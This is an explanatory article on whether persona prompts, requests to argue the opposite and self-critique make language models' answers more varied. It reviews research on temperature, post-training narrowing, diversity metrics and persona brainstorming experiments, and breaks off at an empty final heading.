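# Persona prompts and asking a model to argue the opposite: do they broaden the range of answers a language model gives?

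## What is a model's default answer, and how are these prompts meant to change it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting what is likely to come next from the text so far. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. When many people ask one of them the same open question, such as what business to start or what it thinks of a policy, they tend to get the same few answers, even though the question has many good ones. A model's default answer is the one it gives most often when the user adds no further instruction.

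Users can try to get past a model's default answer without retraining the model. They can tell it to answer as a particular person, ask it for the case against a position, or ask it to find fault with what it has just written. Researchers disagree about how much these prompts change beyond the wording of the answer.

### Sampling and temperature

A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. This is called sampling. A single different draw can change the rest of the answer, so the same question can get different answers in two sessions. Resampling means asking the question again in a new session, where the model does not see its earlier answer. It is the natural baseline for prompts meant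 to broaden the range of answers, because resampling alone produces some variety.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. In the form that *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) gives, a token with probability p(x) gets the new probability

p(x)^(1/t) / Σ p(y)^(1/t),

where t is the temperature and the sum runs over all the candidates. At t = 1 nothing changes. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A temperature of 2 turns these into 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, while a temperature of 0.5 turns them into 0.96, 0.03 and 0.004.

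Temperature changes the probabilities of the candidate next tokens but not their ranking, and a high setting makes both sensible alternatives and nonsense more likely. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025), which counts a text as novel only if it is both original and good, found that novelty first rose with temperature, then fell as quality declined. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) found only a weak link between temperature and novelty in stories, and a negative one between temperature and coherence.

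Some models no longer let users adjust the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature and related controls, according to the *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't accept sampling settings either, according to a table that a user posted in the thread *Request for Compatibility Matrix* on OpenAI's forum. People who use these models can vary the answers mainly by changing the wording of the prompt.

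### How post-training narrows the choice

Developers train a chatbot's model in two phases. First, the model learns to predict an enormous amount of text by many writers, which produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and give answers people prefer. This phase usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Next, preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Reinforcement learning often follows, rewarding answers that pass some check.

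Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the loss of variety through these stages in Olmo 3, a family of small open models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks. The version trained to reason at length before answering lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning at the fine-tuning stage, where it imitated two "teacher" models. The ordinary chat version lost 38% there and another 23% in preference training. By the end, the reasoning version had kept 38% of the base model's variety and the chat version 34%. Models that went straight to reinforcement learning, skipping the first two stages, kept 93% but were much less accurate.

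On story-writing prompts, the reasoning model's stories became more varied in vocabulary but more similar in meaning. Their score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average distance in meaning between them fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Not all of this narrowing is a loss, since a base model's answers differ partly because many of them are wrong. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety again among correct answers only, on six tasks with checkable results. Less than a tenth of the narrowing remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following instructions. In comparisons judged by another model, the post-trained models' stories also beat the base model's more than 97% of the time. The narrowing is harder to justify on questions about values, which have no answer key. On those questions, the reasoning model's variety fell by nearly four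 fifths.

Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's outputs on a few likely answers when many would be acceptable. One suspected cause is that human raters prefer typical-sounding text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures mode collapse by taking the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and dividing the model's figure by that of the population it should resemble. A ratio above 1 is mode collapse. For example, if people split evenly between two options, two of their answers match half the time. If a model picks one option nine times in ten, two of its answers match 82% of the time, which gives a ratio of 1.64.

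On three large social surveys, three of the four small chat models tested had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers varied less than people's. On programming problems, the same four models ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one varied more than the human programmers did. Further training on people's answers brought ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1. Mode collapse is therefore common, but it depends on the model and the task and is not inherent in the technology.

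### The Artificial Hivemind

The best-known demonstration that models give a narrow range of answers is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that real users had typed into a chatbot and chose 100 of them. They drew 50 answers to each request from each of more than 70 models, and reported 25 of the models in detail. They used fairly loose sampling settings, with a temperature of 1.

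The researchers compared answers using embedding similarity, a score of how alike two texts are, computed from the lists of numbers a model uses to represent them. Answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When a model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Switching to another company's model added less variety than one might expect, since the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar answers to each request from the pool of 25 models. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if each model's answers had been distinct from the others'. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba gave the same motto, word for word, when asked to write one for a self-help page. When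 all 25 models wrote a metaphor about time, most wrote that time is a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) accept much of the data but dispute its interpretation. They point out that any two answers to the same request share a topic, length and tone, which all raise their similarity score. They paired answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Those pairs scored about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of them passed 0.8. Real same-request pairs pass 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the raw figures suggest. Nobody has collected a matching set of human answers, and people have also long compared time to a river.

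The repetition persists in models newer than those in the original study. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the request for a time metaphor, and eleven others like it, to 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between answers from the same model was 0.805. The river appeared in 80.5% of the time metaphors and the weaver in 13.6%. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics, so it makes the case for a hivemind look stronger than most of the other topics would.

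The count also included time as a sculptor, a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. Models gave these answers without a special prompt, which is some reason to think that a prompt could make them more common. The evidence is weaker than the list suggests, because many of the rarer images came from five models that tended to offer several metaphors at once. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river.

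### Three ways of asking

A typical default answer to the question "Should cities ban cars from their centres?" might favour restrictions, mention clean air and safer streets, and recommend exemptions and better buses.

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a person the user describes. The user might write, "You are a retired nurse who lives in a village with no bus and drives into the city for hospital appointments. Should cities ban cars from their centres?"

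An opposing-case prompt asks a model to argue against a stated position, such as "Give the strongest case against banning cars from city centres." Psychologists have long studied a similar technique in people, asking whether they judge better after they consider the opposite of what they believe.

In self-critique, the user follows the model's first answer with a prompt such as "What are the weakest points in your answer? Revise it." The model then predicts its second answer from text that includes the first. This gives it something definite to improve, but may also keep the second answer close to the first.

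These prompts all work differently from temperature. A model's probabilities depend on all the preceding text, so adding a sentence about a village with no bus can change which continuation is most likely. Temperature only makes the existing probabilities more or less even, without changing their order.

In the first phase of training, a model learns from the writing of millions of people. It has presumably read a villager's complaint about car bans as well as a planner's case for them, but its default answer may leave out the complaint. Persona prompts and requests to argue the opposite are meant to bring out such missing views. *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes that a sufficiently varied set of personas could activate lines of thought that the model contains but would otherwise not use.

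These prompts can work only if the missing view is still available after post-training and the prompt brings up that view rather than a caricature of the person who holds it. Karouzos and colleagues cast doubt on the first condition. They conclude that changes at the time of use cannot restore lost variety on their own, because the reasoning model's answers were no more varied when they switched its written reasoning off. That test is narrow because it didn't change what the model was asked, which a persona or a request for the opposing case does.

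### The default character

A base model can continue a pirate's monologue as readily as a tax adviser's letter. Post-training teaches it to play one role, the helpful AI assistant, and a persona prompt instructs it to play a different one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, when they switch roles.

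The researchers wrote instructions for 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and swarm, and had each model answer 240 questions in every role under five versions of the instruction. While the model wrote, they recorded its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They discarded answers in which the model did not take on the role and averaged the activations from the rest, which gave each role a position in a space of many dimensions. They then used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most. In all three models, bards, ghosts and other fanciful characters lay towards one end of this direction, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants lay towards the other. The model's ordinary assistant character was almost at the extreme of the consultants' end.

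Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average position of the default assistant minus the average position of the roles. To check that it affects behaviour, they pushed a model's activations along it while the model was writing. When Qwen was told to be a debugger and asked its name, it normally replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. When they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience.

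When given a persona close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or researcher, the models typically took on the job but still described themselves as an AI. A model's distance from its default character also changed during a conversation, depending mostly on the user's latest message. Practical how-to questions kept the model near that default, while emotional disclosures or requests for a particular authorial voice drew it away. A persona set up in the first message may therefore fade once the user starts asking practical questions.

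The study supports part of the reasoning behind persona prompts. Lu and colleagues ran the same answers through the base version of Gemma and found nearly the same directions, which suggests that the characters come from the original training text and that post-training selects among them.

The study shows much less about what the answers contain. On ordinary chat answers, the directions that separate the roles accounted for 19% to 34% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects subject matter and syntax. An answer about car bans in a pirate's voice could lie far along the axis and still repeat the planner's argument point for point. A consultant's answer could raise a consideration the default had missed, yet lie close to the default. When pushed hardest, Llama and Gemma became mystical and theatrical, which is a large change in style but not evidence of a new opinion.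 The three models were also already much less capable than the best ones when the study came out, and none used a reasoning step.

### Different from one another, or closer to people?

A prompt can broaden a model's answers by making them differ more from one another in substance, or by making them reach more of the views that people hold. The second is a matter of human coverage, the share of the positions or response patterns found among people that the model's answers also reach. Ten answers on car bans could each give a different reason and still have low human coverage if they all come from the standpoint of someone who lives near a tram stop, or if they propose things nobody has ever wanted.

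Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found that a model can give widely varied answers and still miss most of the answers people give. They had each of eight models fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire as 1,144 different personas, and compared the results with the answers of 2,058 people. MiniMax-M2-Her, a model built for role-play, used more of the answer scale than the people did, and its answers varied along more independent dimensions. Yet its coverage was only 0.06, meaning that for 94% of the people, no persona gave answers close to theirs. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, had the best coverage of the eight, at 0.80, although its answers varied along only about half as many dimensions as people's did.

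## How can a new perspective be told from new wording?

Suppose a model's default answer on car bans is that cleaner air would save lives. Asked to answer as a retired nurse, it describes the children with asthma she used to treat. The two answers share hardly any words, but both give air pollution as the reason. If the model instead says, as the nurse, that patients from villages without a bus would miss their appointments, it adds a consideration that the default answer lacked.

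A useful measure of variety should score the missed appointments much higher than the children with asthma. Common measures differ widely in how well they do this. The simplest count repeated words, while the most demanding rely on a person or another model to judge whether two answers make the same point.

### Words and phrases

Lexical diversity is variety in the words and phrases used, whatever they mean. Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan (2025), in *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting*, used several standard scores for it. One is the compression ratio, the size of a set of texts divided by its size after compression, as in a zip file. Repetitive text shrinks more, so a high ratio means low diversity. The n-gram diversity score is the number of distinct runs of consecutive words divided by the total number of runs, summed over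 runs of different lengths. Self-repetition measures how often long runs recur across different answers.

These scores depend heavily on length, because a long text has more chances to repeat itself. Kambhatla and colleagues gave 100 creative-writing prompts to DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, with and without an instruction to write no more than a person had written. The limit alone cut self-repetition from 0.86 to 0.11 and raised the n-gram score from 3.15 to 3.32. Detailed personas without a limit raised the n-gram score only to 3.26. A persona may therefore get a higher lexical score only because its answers are shorter.

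Lexical scores also reach their maximum early, since two answers that already share no phrases cannot share fewer. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) compared these scores with a model's ratings of variety on a five-level scale. The n-gram scores were near their maximum by level 2 or 3, while embedding distances kept rising up to the highest level. Variety in vocabulary and variety in meaning can also change in opposite directions, as they did in Olmo 3's stories during post-training.

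### Embedding similarity

Training teaches an embedding model to give similar lists of numbers to texts with related meanings. If a and b are the lists for two texts, the usual similarity score is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Researchers often subtract the score from 1 and call the result a distance.

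Ideas with similar meanings do not always get similar lists. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) asked people and models for ideas to help with fitness. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables every day, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit, such as apples and cherries, every day. These two ideas scored only 0.37 for similarity. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app.

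Embeddings exaggerate how much more varied people's answers are than a model's, because people word the same idea in many ways, while a model tends to word different ideas in the same way. Deng and colleagues found that the gap between people and the default model was two to three times as large when measured with embeddings as with categories of meaning. Both methods ranked the tested prompts in the same order, so embeddings distorted the size of the differences but not the ranking.

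Persona prompts are especially prone to this fault because a persona changes the voice of an answer even when it changes nothing else. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors, first plainly and then as a poet known for startling imagery. The persona raised the effective rank of the answers' embeddings, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the answers vary, from 17.4 to 28.9 on average within a single model. But when a model sorted the answers by core idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, a change that could easily be due to chance.

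The poet persona may still have had some effect. Among the answers that the model could sort by idea, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share of answers that it could not assign to any idea rose from 20% to at least 39%, and it is unclear from the count whether those answers contain new ideas or only obscure phrasing.

Measured diversity also depends on the embedding model. *emb-diversity* (2026) compared about 800 human essays with a similar number written by language models on the same topics. With an embedding model trained on meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With one trained on writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. Both sets covered the same range of topics, and differences between topics probably account for most of the distance in meaning, so the near tie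 doesn't show that the models had as many ideas as people.

Opposing-case prompts raise a different problem, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls negation blindness. Embedding similarity follows topic so closely that it can miss the effect of a "not". For example, "Cities should ban cars" and "Cities should not ban cars" express opposite views but share a topic and nearly all their words. A prompt that reverses a model's conclusion may therefore score much lower for diversity than one that only makes its prose more flowery.

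Even if all the distances were right, researchers would still have to combine them into one score. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates three things such a score could reflect. Variety is the number of different kinds of answer, balance is how evenly the answers are spread among those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another.

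The most common score, the average distance between pairs, combines the three. If half the answers in a large pool give one idea and half give another, at a distance of 1, two random answers differ half the time and the average distance is 0.5. If the pool instead has ten equally common ideas, each at a distance of 0.5 from the others, two random answers differ 90% of the time, but the average distance is only 0.45, so the pool with ten ideas scores lower than the pool with two.

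Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on collections of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. In each series of five collections, they increased only the variety, the balance or the disparity, and checked whether each measure ranked the collections correctly. Several measures beat average distance on all three, and the researchers advise against using average distance, which is also the basis of the best-known figures on the Artificial Hivemind. Graph entropy did best overall, but some results changed with the embedding model, and nobody knows whether findings on single sentences hold for whole answers.

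### Sorting ideas by meaning

Deng and colleagues largely avoided embeddings by sorting each idea in three ways: by the part of fitness it serves, the psychological need it meets and the form the product takes. A model first labelled the ideas freely, producing 192 labels, and then merged these into 21 categories. The researchers split, merged and added categories until they had nine for parts of fitness, nine for needs and ten for product forms. Finally, GPT-4o gave every idea one category of each kind.

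Take two ideas, a coaching subscription for runners who want to get faster and a smart kettlebell that tracks a lifter's progress. They would get these categories:

| | Part of fitness | Psychological need | Product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching subscription | Cardio & Endurance | Progress & Mastery | Subscription / Coaching |
| Smart kettlebell | Strength & Muscle | Progress & Mastery | Smart Equipment |

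Deng and colleagues calculate three scores from such a table. The number of distinct categories is 5 out of a possible 28, rather than 6, because the two ideas share a psychological need. The number of distinct combinations is 2, out of a possible 9 × 9 × 10 = 810. The average distance is 2, out of a possible 3, because the ideas differ in two of the three columns. Rewording the kettlebell idea in a pirate's voice would not change any of these scores.

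The results depend on how fine the categories are. The smart kettlebell and the smart jump rope would probably differ only in the part of fitness they serve, so this method also treats them as fairly similar. A smart kettlebell and a smart dumbbell would share all three categories and count as a single combination. The scheme has no "other" category, so an idea unlike anything the researchers planned for has to go into an existing category or be left out of the count.

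Sorting also takes some judgement. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the same ideas and chose the same category as GPT-4o 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.70.

### Do two arguments make the same point?

Opinions on car bans cannot be broken into a table of standard parts the way products can, so researchers who study arguments usually extract the claims from each answer and compare them.

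Extracting the opinions from each answer before any measurement removes much of the persona's voice. In *More Is Not More* (Yao, 2026), a model reduced each answer to single opinions that someone could agree or disagree with, leaving out factual statements, practical advice, hedging and anything the persona said about itself. For example, if a nurse persona mentioned her years on the ward and said that a ban harms rural patients, only her view of the ban would be kept. A human check of 398 samples found that 98.2% of the extractions were correct.

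In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) extracted the main and supporting arguments from essays by people and by models. Another model then compared the arguments in pairs and labelled each pair equivalent, strongly overlapping, weakly overlapping or different. The researchers counted the first two labels as a match. They call an argument unique if it matches no other from the same group of writers in the same debate.

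Small groups look more original than large ones, because each argument has fewer others to match. Kim and colleagues correct for this by calculating the share of arguments that would be unique in a random sample of a fixed size, m:

U_m(G) = (1/|G|) Σ C(|G| − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(|G| − 1, m − 1).

Here |G| is the number of arguments in the group, dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction after the Σ is the chance that a sample containing argument i contains none of its matches.

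Suppose five answers support or oppose a car ban. Three say it would clean the air, one says rural patients would miss appointments, and one says shops would lose deliveries. A sample size of five includes all of these arguments. Each clean-air argument matches two others, while the remaining two arguments match none and are therefore unique, so the rate is 2/5, or 40%.

In a sample of three, each argument appears with two of the other four. Only one of the six possible pairs leaves out both matches of a clean-air argument, so each clean-air argument is unique one time in six. The rate is therefore (3 × 1/6 + 2 × 1) / 5, or 50%. The arguments have not changed, so comparing 50% from one group with 40% from another would be a mistake if the sample sizes differed.

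The unique rate does not count distinct points. If two of the five answers had mentioned clean air, two had mentioned rural patients and one had mentioned deliveries, they would still make three points, but their unique rate at a sample size of five would be 20%.

### Variety within and between personas

Persona answers can vary because each persona gives many different answers or because different personas give different answers. Once the answers are sorted into categories, information theory provides an exact way to separate these two sources of variation.

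Let Y be the category of an answer and P the persona that gave it. The entropy of the answers, measured in bits, is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y),

where p(y) is the share of answers in category y. Entropy is 0 if all the answers are the same and 2 bits if four answers are equally common. H(Y|P) is the average entropy of the answers within a single persona. I(Y;P), the mutual information, is the amount by which knowing the persona reduces uncertainty about the answer. The three quantities always satisfy

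H(Y) = H(Y|P) + I(Y;P).

In words, the variety of the pooled answers equals the average variety within a persona plus the variety that comes from differences between personas.

Suppose there are four possible answers on car bans: a full ban, a ban at rush hour, a charge for driving in, and no restriction. A default model gives the first 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Its entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 3 × 0.1 × 3.322, or 1.36 bits. Now let four personas answer equally often:

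| How the personas answer | Within a persona, H(Y\|P) | Between personas, I(Y;P) | Pool, H(Y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All keep the default's 70/10/10/10 split | 1.36 | 0 | 1.36 |
| Each always gives a different answer | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Each gives a different answer 70% of the time and each of the others 10% | 1.36 | 0.64 | 2 |
| All always give the same answer in different voices | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, every persona is narrower than the default model, but together the personas give all four answers equally often. A researcher would conclude that personas narrow a model's answers if they studied one persona at a time, but broaden them if they studied only the pool. In the last row, the pool has no variety only because the researcher has sorted the answers by position. If each voice counted as a separate answer, the same texts would score 2 bits.

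Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives an effective number of answers. The default model's 1.36 bits correspond to about 2.6 equally common answers, and 2 bits correspond to 4. Schaeffer and colleagues' effective number of ideas is the same kind of figure.

Researchers need several answers from each persona to use this identity. With only one answer per persona, the measured variety within each persona is zero, so all the variety appears to come from differences between personas, even if the model ignored them.

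*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) extends the idea to embeddings, so nobody has to sort the answers into groups first. The Vendi score is an effective number of distinct items, based on how similar they are. Because the score is the exponential of an entropy, its two parts multiply instead of adding. One is the diversity that remains for a given prompt, and the other is the diversity that comes from differences between prompts. The same calculation works with personas in place of prompts, but faults in the embeddings affect the result.

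Personas can give very different answers without resembling real people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) compared simulated survey respondents with real people who had matching attributes. These attributes explained substantially more of the variation in the simulated answers than in the real ones. For example, retired nurses disagree about car bans, so a retired-nurse persona that always gives the same answer is more predictable than the people it describes.

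### What a fair test needs

A test of persona prompts should compare them with an equal number of plain resamples, because answers to the same prompt also differ by chance. To measure this difference, Yao randomly split a model's plain answers to the same prompt into two halves. About 30% of the groups of similar opinions in one half had no close match in the other. If 30% of the opinions from a set of personas are missing from the default answers, chance alone could therefore explain it. Yao subtracts this baseline from such comparisons.

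Equal numbers of answers may contain different numbers of ideas. In Yao's experiment, the plain answers to a question contained 338 opinions on average, and those from the most detailed personas contained 204, so a simple count of the kinds of opinion would have favored the plain answers. Yao instead repeatedly drew the same number of opinions from each set and averaged the results, a method ecologists call rarefaction and use to compare numbers of species. Measured this way, the personas covered 13% to 61% more kinds of opinion, depending on the model.

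Comparing a model with people is fair only if both do the same task. Deng and colleagues point out that earlier studies often gave the model help that the human participants never received. Such studies cannot show whether the help fixed a weakness in the model or would have helped people too. In their own experiments, Deng and colleagues gave people and models the same request for ten ideas, as well as a version in which both first listed short ideas and then revised them to be more different.

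Researchers also have to make sure that people wrote the answers they use for comparison. Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people for their first experiment and kept 99, excluding those who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers to three prompts from human participants, but did not use the set as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

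Answers should count toward diversity only if they make sense and address the question. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o's fitness ideas were often too garbled to sort, so Deng and colleagues reported no diversity score for them. Yao acknowledges that the scores in *More Is Not More* could reward implausible or off-topic opinions. A better standard is the definition of content diversity in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), which requires different perspectives on the same subject.

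Keeping only the answers that an automatic evaluator scores highest could discard the unusual arguments that the prompt was meant to bring out. Kim and colleagues tried six automatic evaluators, and all six preferred essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. A yes-or-no check of whether each answer is relevant and plausible carries less of this risk.

Most of these methods use a model as a judge, which can overestimate or underestimate variety. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a judge can separate answers that mean the same thing, which inflates variety, or group different answers together, which hides it. It cites audits that found about 94% accuracy on short factual questions, but deciding whether two arguments make the same point is harder. Two of the *Argument Collapse* researchers each labelled 100 pairs of arguments and chose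 the same one of four labels 72% of the time. They agreed on whether the arguments substantially overlapped 90% of the time, and the model judge agreed with each of them on this question 93% of the time. Claims about overlap therefore have better support than claims that depend on the exact label.

Researchers can also run the judge repeatedly. *IdeaTaste* (2026) ran its judge five times on the same pairs of research proposals, comparing the problem, motivation, approach and other parts separately. On most parts, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

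Consistent ratings can still share a bias. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that models tend to rate text like their own more highly, and that their ratings change with the wording of the instructions and the choice of judge. A judge model from a different company and a sample of human labels help expose such errors. Human ratings also need care, because people who rate the variety of a set of texts often let the quality of the texts affect their ratings.

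*One Model, Many Modes* found a rank correlation of 0.91 between the judge's novelty ratings and the embedding scores when it compared averages across 60 combinations of model, task and method. The two measures agreed less on individual answers. It is therefore safer to conclude that one prompt yields more novelty than another on average than to conclude that a particular answer is new. However, two measures can also agree because both respond to the same change in style.

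## Do personas widen the range of ideas in brainstorming?

A company looking for a new product needs ideas that differ from one another. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) warns that a model's product ideas can each earn high ratings while the set stays narrow. A list of 100 ideas may then offer only a few real choices. Researchers have been trying to widen such lists with personas since at least 2024, and the results depend heavily on whether they use one persona or many.

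### An early comparison of 35 prompts

Meincke, Mollick and Terwiesch (2024), in *Prompting Diverse Ideas*, asked GPT-4 for physical products that American college students could buy for less than about $50. They compared 35 prompts, and for most of them collected 100 ideas in each of ten sessions. Business students had earlier worked on the same task, which provided a human set for comparison. The score was the average embedding similarity between the ideas in a set, so a lower figure means more variety:

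| Source of the ideas | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Business students | 0.243 |
| GPT-4, chain-of-thought prompt | 0.255 |
| GPT-4 as an "extremely creative entrepreneur" | 0.348 |
| GPT-4 as Steve Jobs | 0.368 |
| GPT-4, with the promise of a $200 tip | 0.374 |
| GPT-4, plain request | 0.377 |
| GPT-4 as "the most boring person alive" | 0.383 |
| GPT-4 as an entrepreneur | 0.406 |

Most personas made little difference to how varied GPT-4's ideas were. The ideas were slightly more varied with a Steve Jobs persona than with no persona, and slightly less varied with the most boring person alive. The entrepreneur persona also made them more repetitive. Meincke and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be noise. In a sample of about 1,200 ideas from across the prompts, a collapsible laundry hamper and a portable smoothie maker each appeared 30 times.

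The prompt that came closest to the students in range of ideas had GPT-4 first list 100 short titles, then revise them to be bolder and more different from each other, and finally describe each product. This is called chain-of-thought prompting, after a technique for making models solve problems in steps.

Demanding variety did not have the same effect. When the prompt for the extremely creative entrepreneur persona also included the statement that no two ideas were the same and that all were the most novel the world had ever seen, the similarity score rose from 0.348 to 0.354. A likely reason the three-step prompt worked is that the model has the whole list in its context before it writes any product out in full.

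The three-step prompt also had some advantages in the comparison. It was too long for the version of GPT-4 used for the other prompts, so the researchers ran it on a later version. In a longer test, they ran both this prompt and the plain request on the later version, but dropped about 15% of the runs because the model had classified its titles as bold enough and skipped the revision. The three-step prompt gave more varied ideas than the plain request until about the 750th idea, when the difference disappeared.

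Meincke and colleagues estimated from how often ideas recurred that the plain request could yield about 3,700 distinct ideas and the three-step prompt about 4,700. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, from how often they catch one they have already marked.

The design put personas at a disadvantage. Each set of 100 ideas came from one session with one persona, so the scores measure how much the Steve Jobs persona's ideas differed from one another, but not how much they differed from the boring person's. The students' set, by contrast, combined the ideas of many people. The researchers found that ideas from different prompts overlapped little, which suggested that a mixture of prompts might do better than any single one.

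### One persona per session

Deng and colleagues tested such a mixture, using the fitness ideas they sorted by meaning. In their first study, they collected ten ideas from each of 99 people. They also ran 99 sessions with GPT-4o under each of three conditions, collecting ten ideas per session. The model gave one idea at a time and, like the people, could see its earlier ones.

In the default condition, the model had no persona. In the second, each session had the persona of a different famous person, usually the founder of a fitness business, such as Chip Wilson of the clothing company Lululemon. In the third, each session had an "ordinary" persona drawn at random from a public collection of more than 200,000 invented descriptions.

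The personas were "ordinary" only in that nobody had picked them for the task. They included a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, an award-winning ink chemist and a dairy farmer who sometimes hosts tourists. Most had no obvious connection with exercise.

For 990 ideas from each source, the table counts the categories and the combinations of fitness part, psychological need and product form:

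| Source of the ideas | Categories, out of 28 | Combinations, out of 810 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 28 | 208 |
| Default model | 23 | 89 |
| Model with famous personas | 27 | 164 |
| Model with ordinary personas | 27 | 208 |

Ordinary personas more than doubled the number of combinations and brought the model level with people. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the default model's combinations much less, from 89 to 97. People and ordinary personas were still level when Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the ideas instead of GPT-4o, with 224 combinations for people and 227 for ordinary personas.

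People were slightly ahead in smaller groups. The researchers repeatedly drew ten people or ten sessions at random and counted the combinations in their 100 ideas. The averages were 59.2 for people, 57.4 for ordinary personas, 50.4 for famous ones and 39.5 for the default model.

Deng and colleagues report very strong statistical significance for the differences between the prompts, but their test treats 100 overlapping draws from the same 99 sessions as independent evidence. More draws would make any difference look more certain without adding data. The gap between the default model and the personas is still large enough to be convincing, but the smaller gaps deserve more caution.

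### Where a session starts and how it narrows

Deng and colleagues explain the results with two ideas from the psychology of creativity. The first, knowledge partitioning, is that different people start from different knowledge, so their first ideas differ. A birdwatcher might think of a hiking app that follows migrating birds, while a programmer might think of turning workouts into a game. A model has learned from text by both, but training merges what they wrote into a single set of probabilities that every session starts from.

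The researchers measured partitioning using only first ideas, which nothing earlier in the session could have influenced. In groups of ten, people's first ideas covered an average of 9.0 combinations out of a possible ten. The default model's first ideas covered 6.0, compared with 8.5 when it was given famous personas and 9.5 with ordinary ones. One-line descriptions of ordinary people were therefore enough to make the model's first ideas as varied as people's.

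Fixation is the tendency of early ideas in a session to narrow the later ones. Product developers who see examples of existing products tend to come up with fewer and less novel ideas. Something similar can happen in a model because each idea it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next one. If its first idea is a device that tracks progress, its later ideas are likely to involve sensors and tracking too.

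To measure fixation, let cₙ be the number of different categories in a session's first n ideas. The researchers fitted a straight line to each session,

cₙ ≈ a + βn,

where the slope β is roughly the number of new categories that each further idea adds. It cannot exceed 3, because an idea has only three categories, and a lower slope means more fixation.

The average slope was 1.020 for people and 1.023 for the default model, so the model's ideas ranged as broadly as a person's within a session. Its ideas as a whole were less varied than people's because its sessions resembled one another.

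Ordinary personas lowered the slope to 0.875, or about 1.3 fewer new categories than the default over the nine ideas after the first. The persona stays in the prompt for the whole session, so it influences every idea. Famous personas had a slope of 0.985, too close to the default to count as a difference.

*Assessing and Understanding Creativity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a similar trade-off. Roles such as farmer, merchant and artist made a model's answers more original but lowered its scores for fluency and flexibility. In creativity tests, fluency usually means the number of ideas, and flexibility the number of different kinds of idea.

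A persona can therefore narrow a single list of ideas even though many personas together widen the pool. A model told to be a dairy farmer and asked for ten fitness products in one chat will probably give a less varied list than it would without a persona. The benefit comes from using ten different personas in ten separate chats. This may also be why single personas helped GPT-4 so little in the earlier comparison.

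### Combining personas with chain-of-thought prompting

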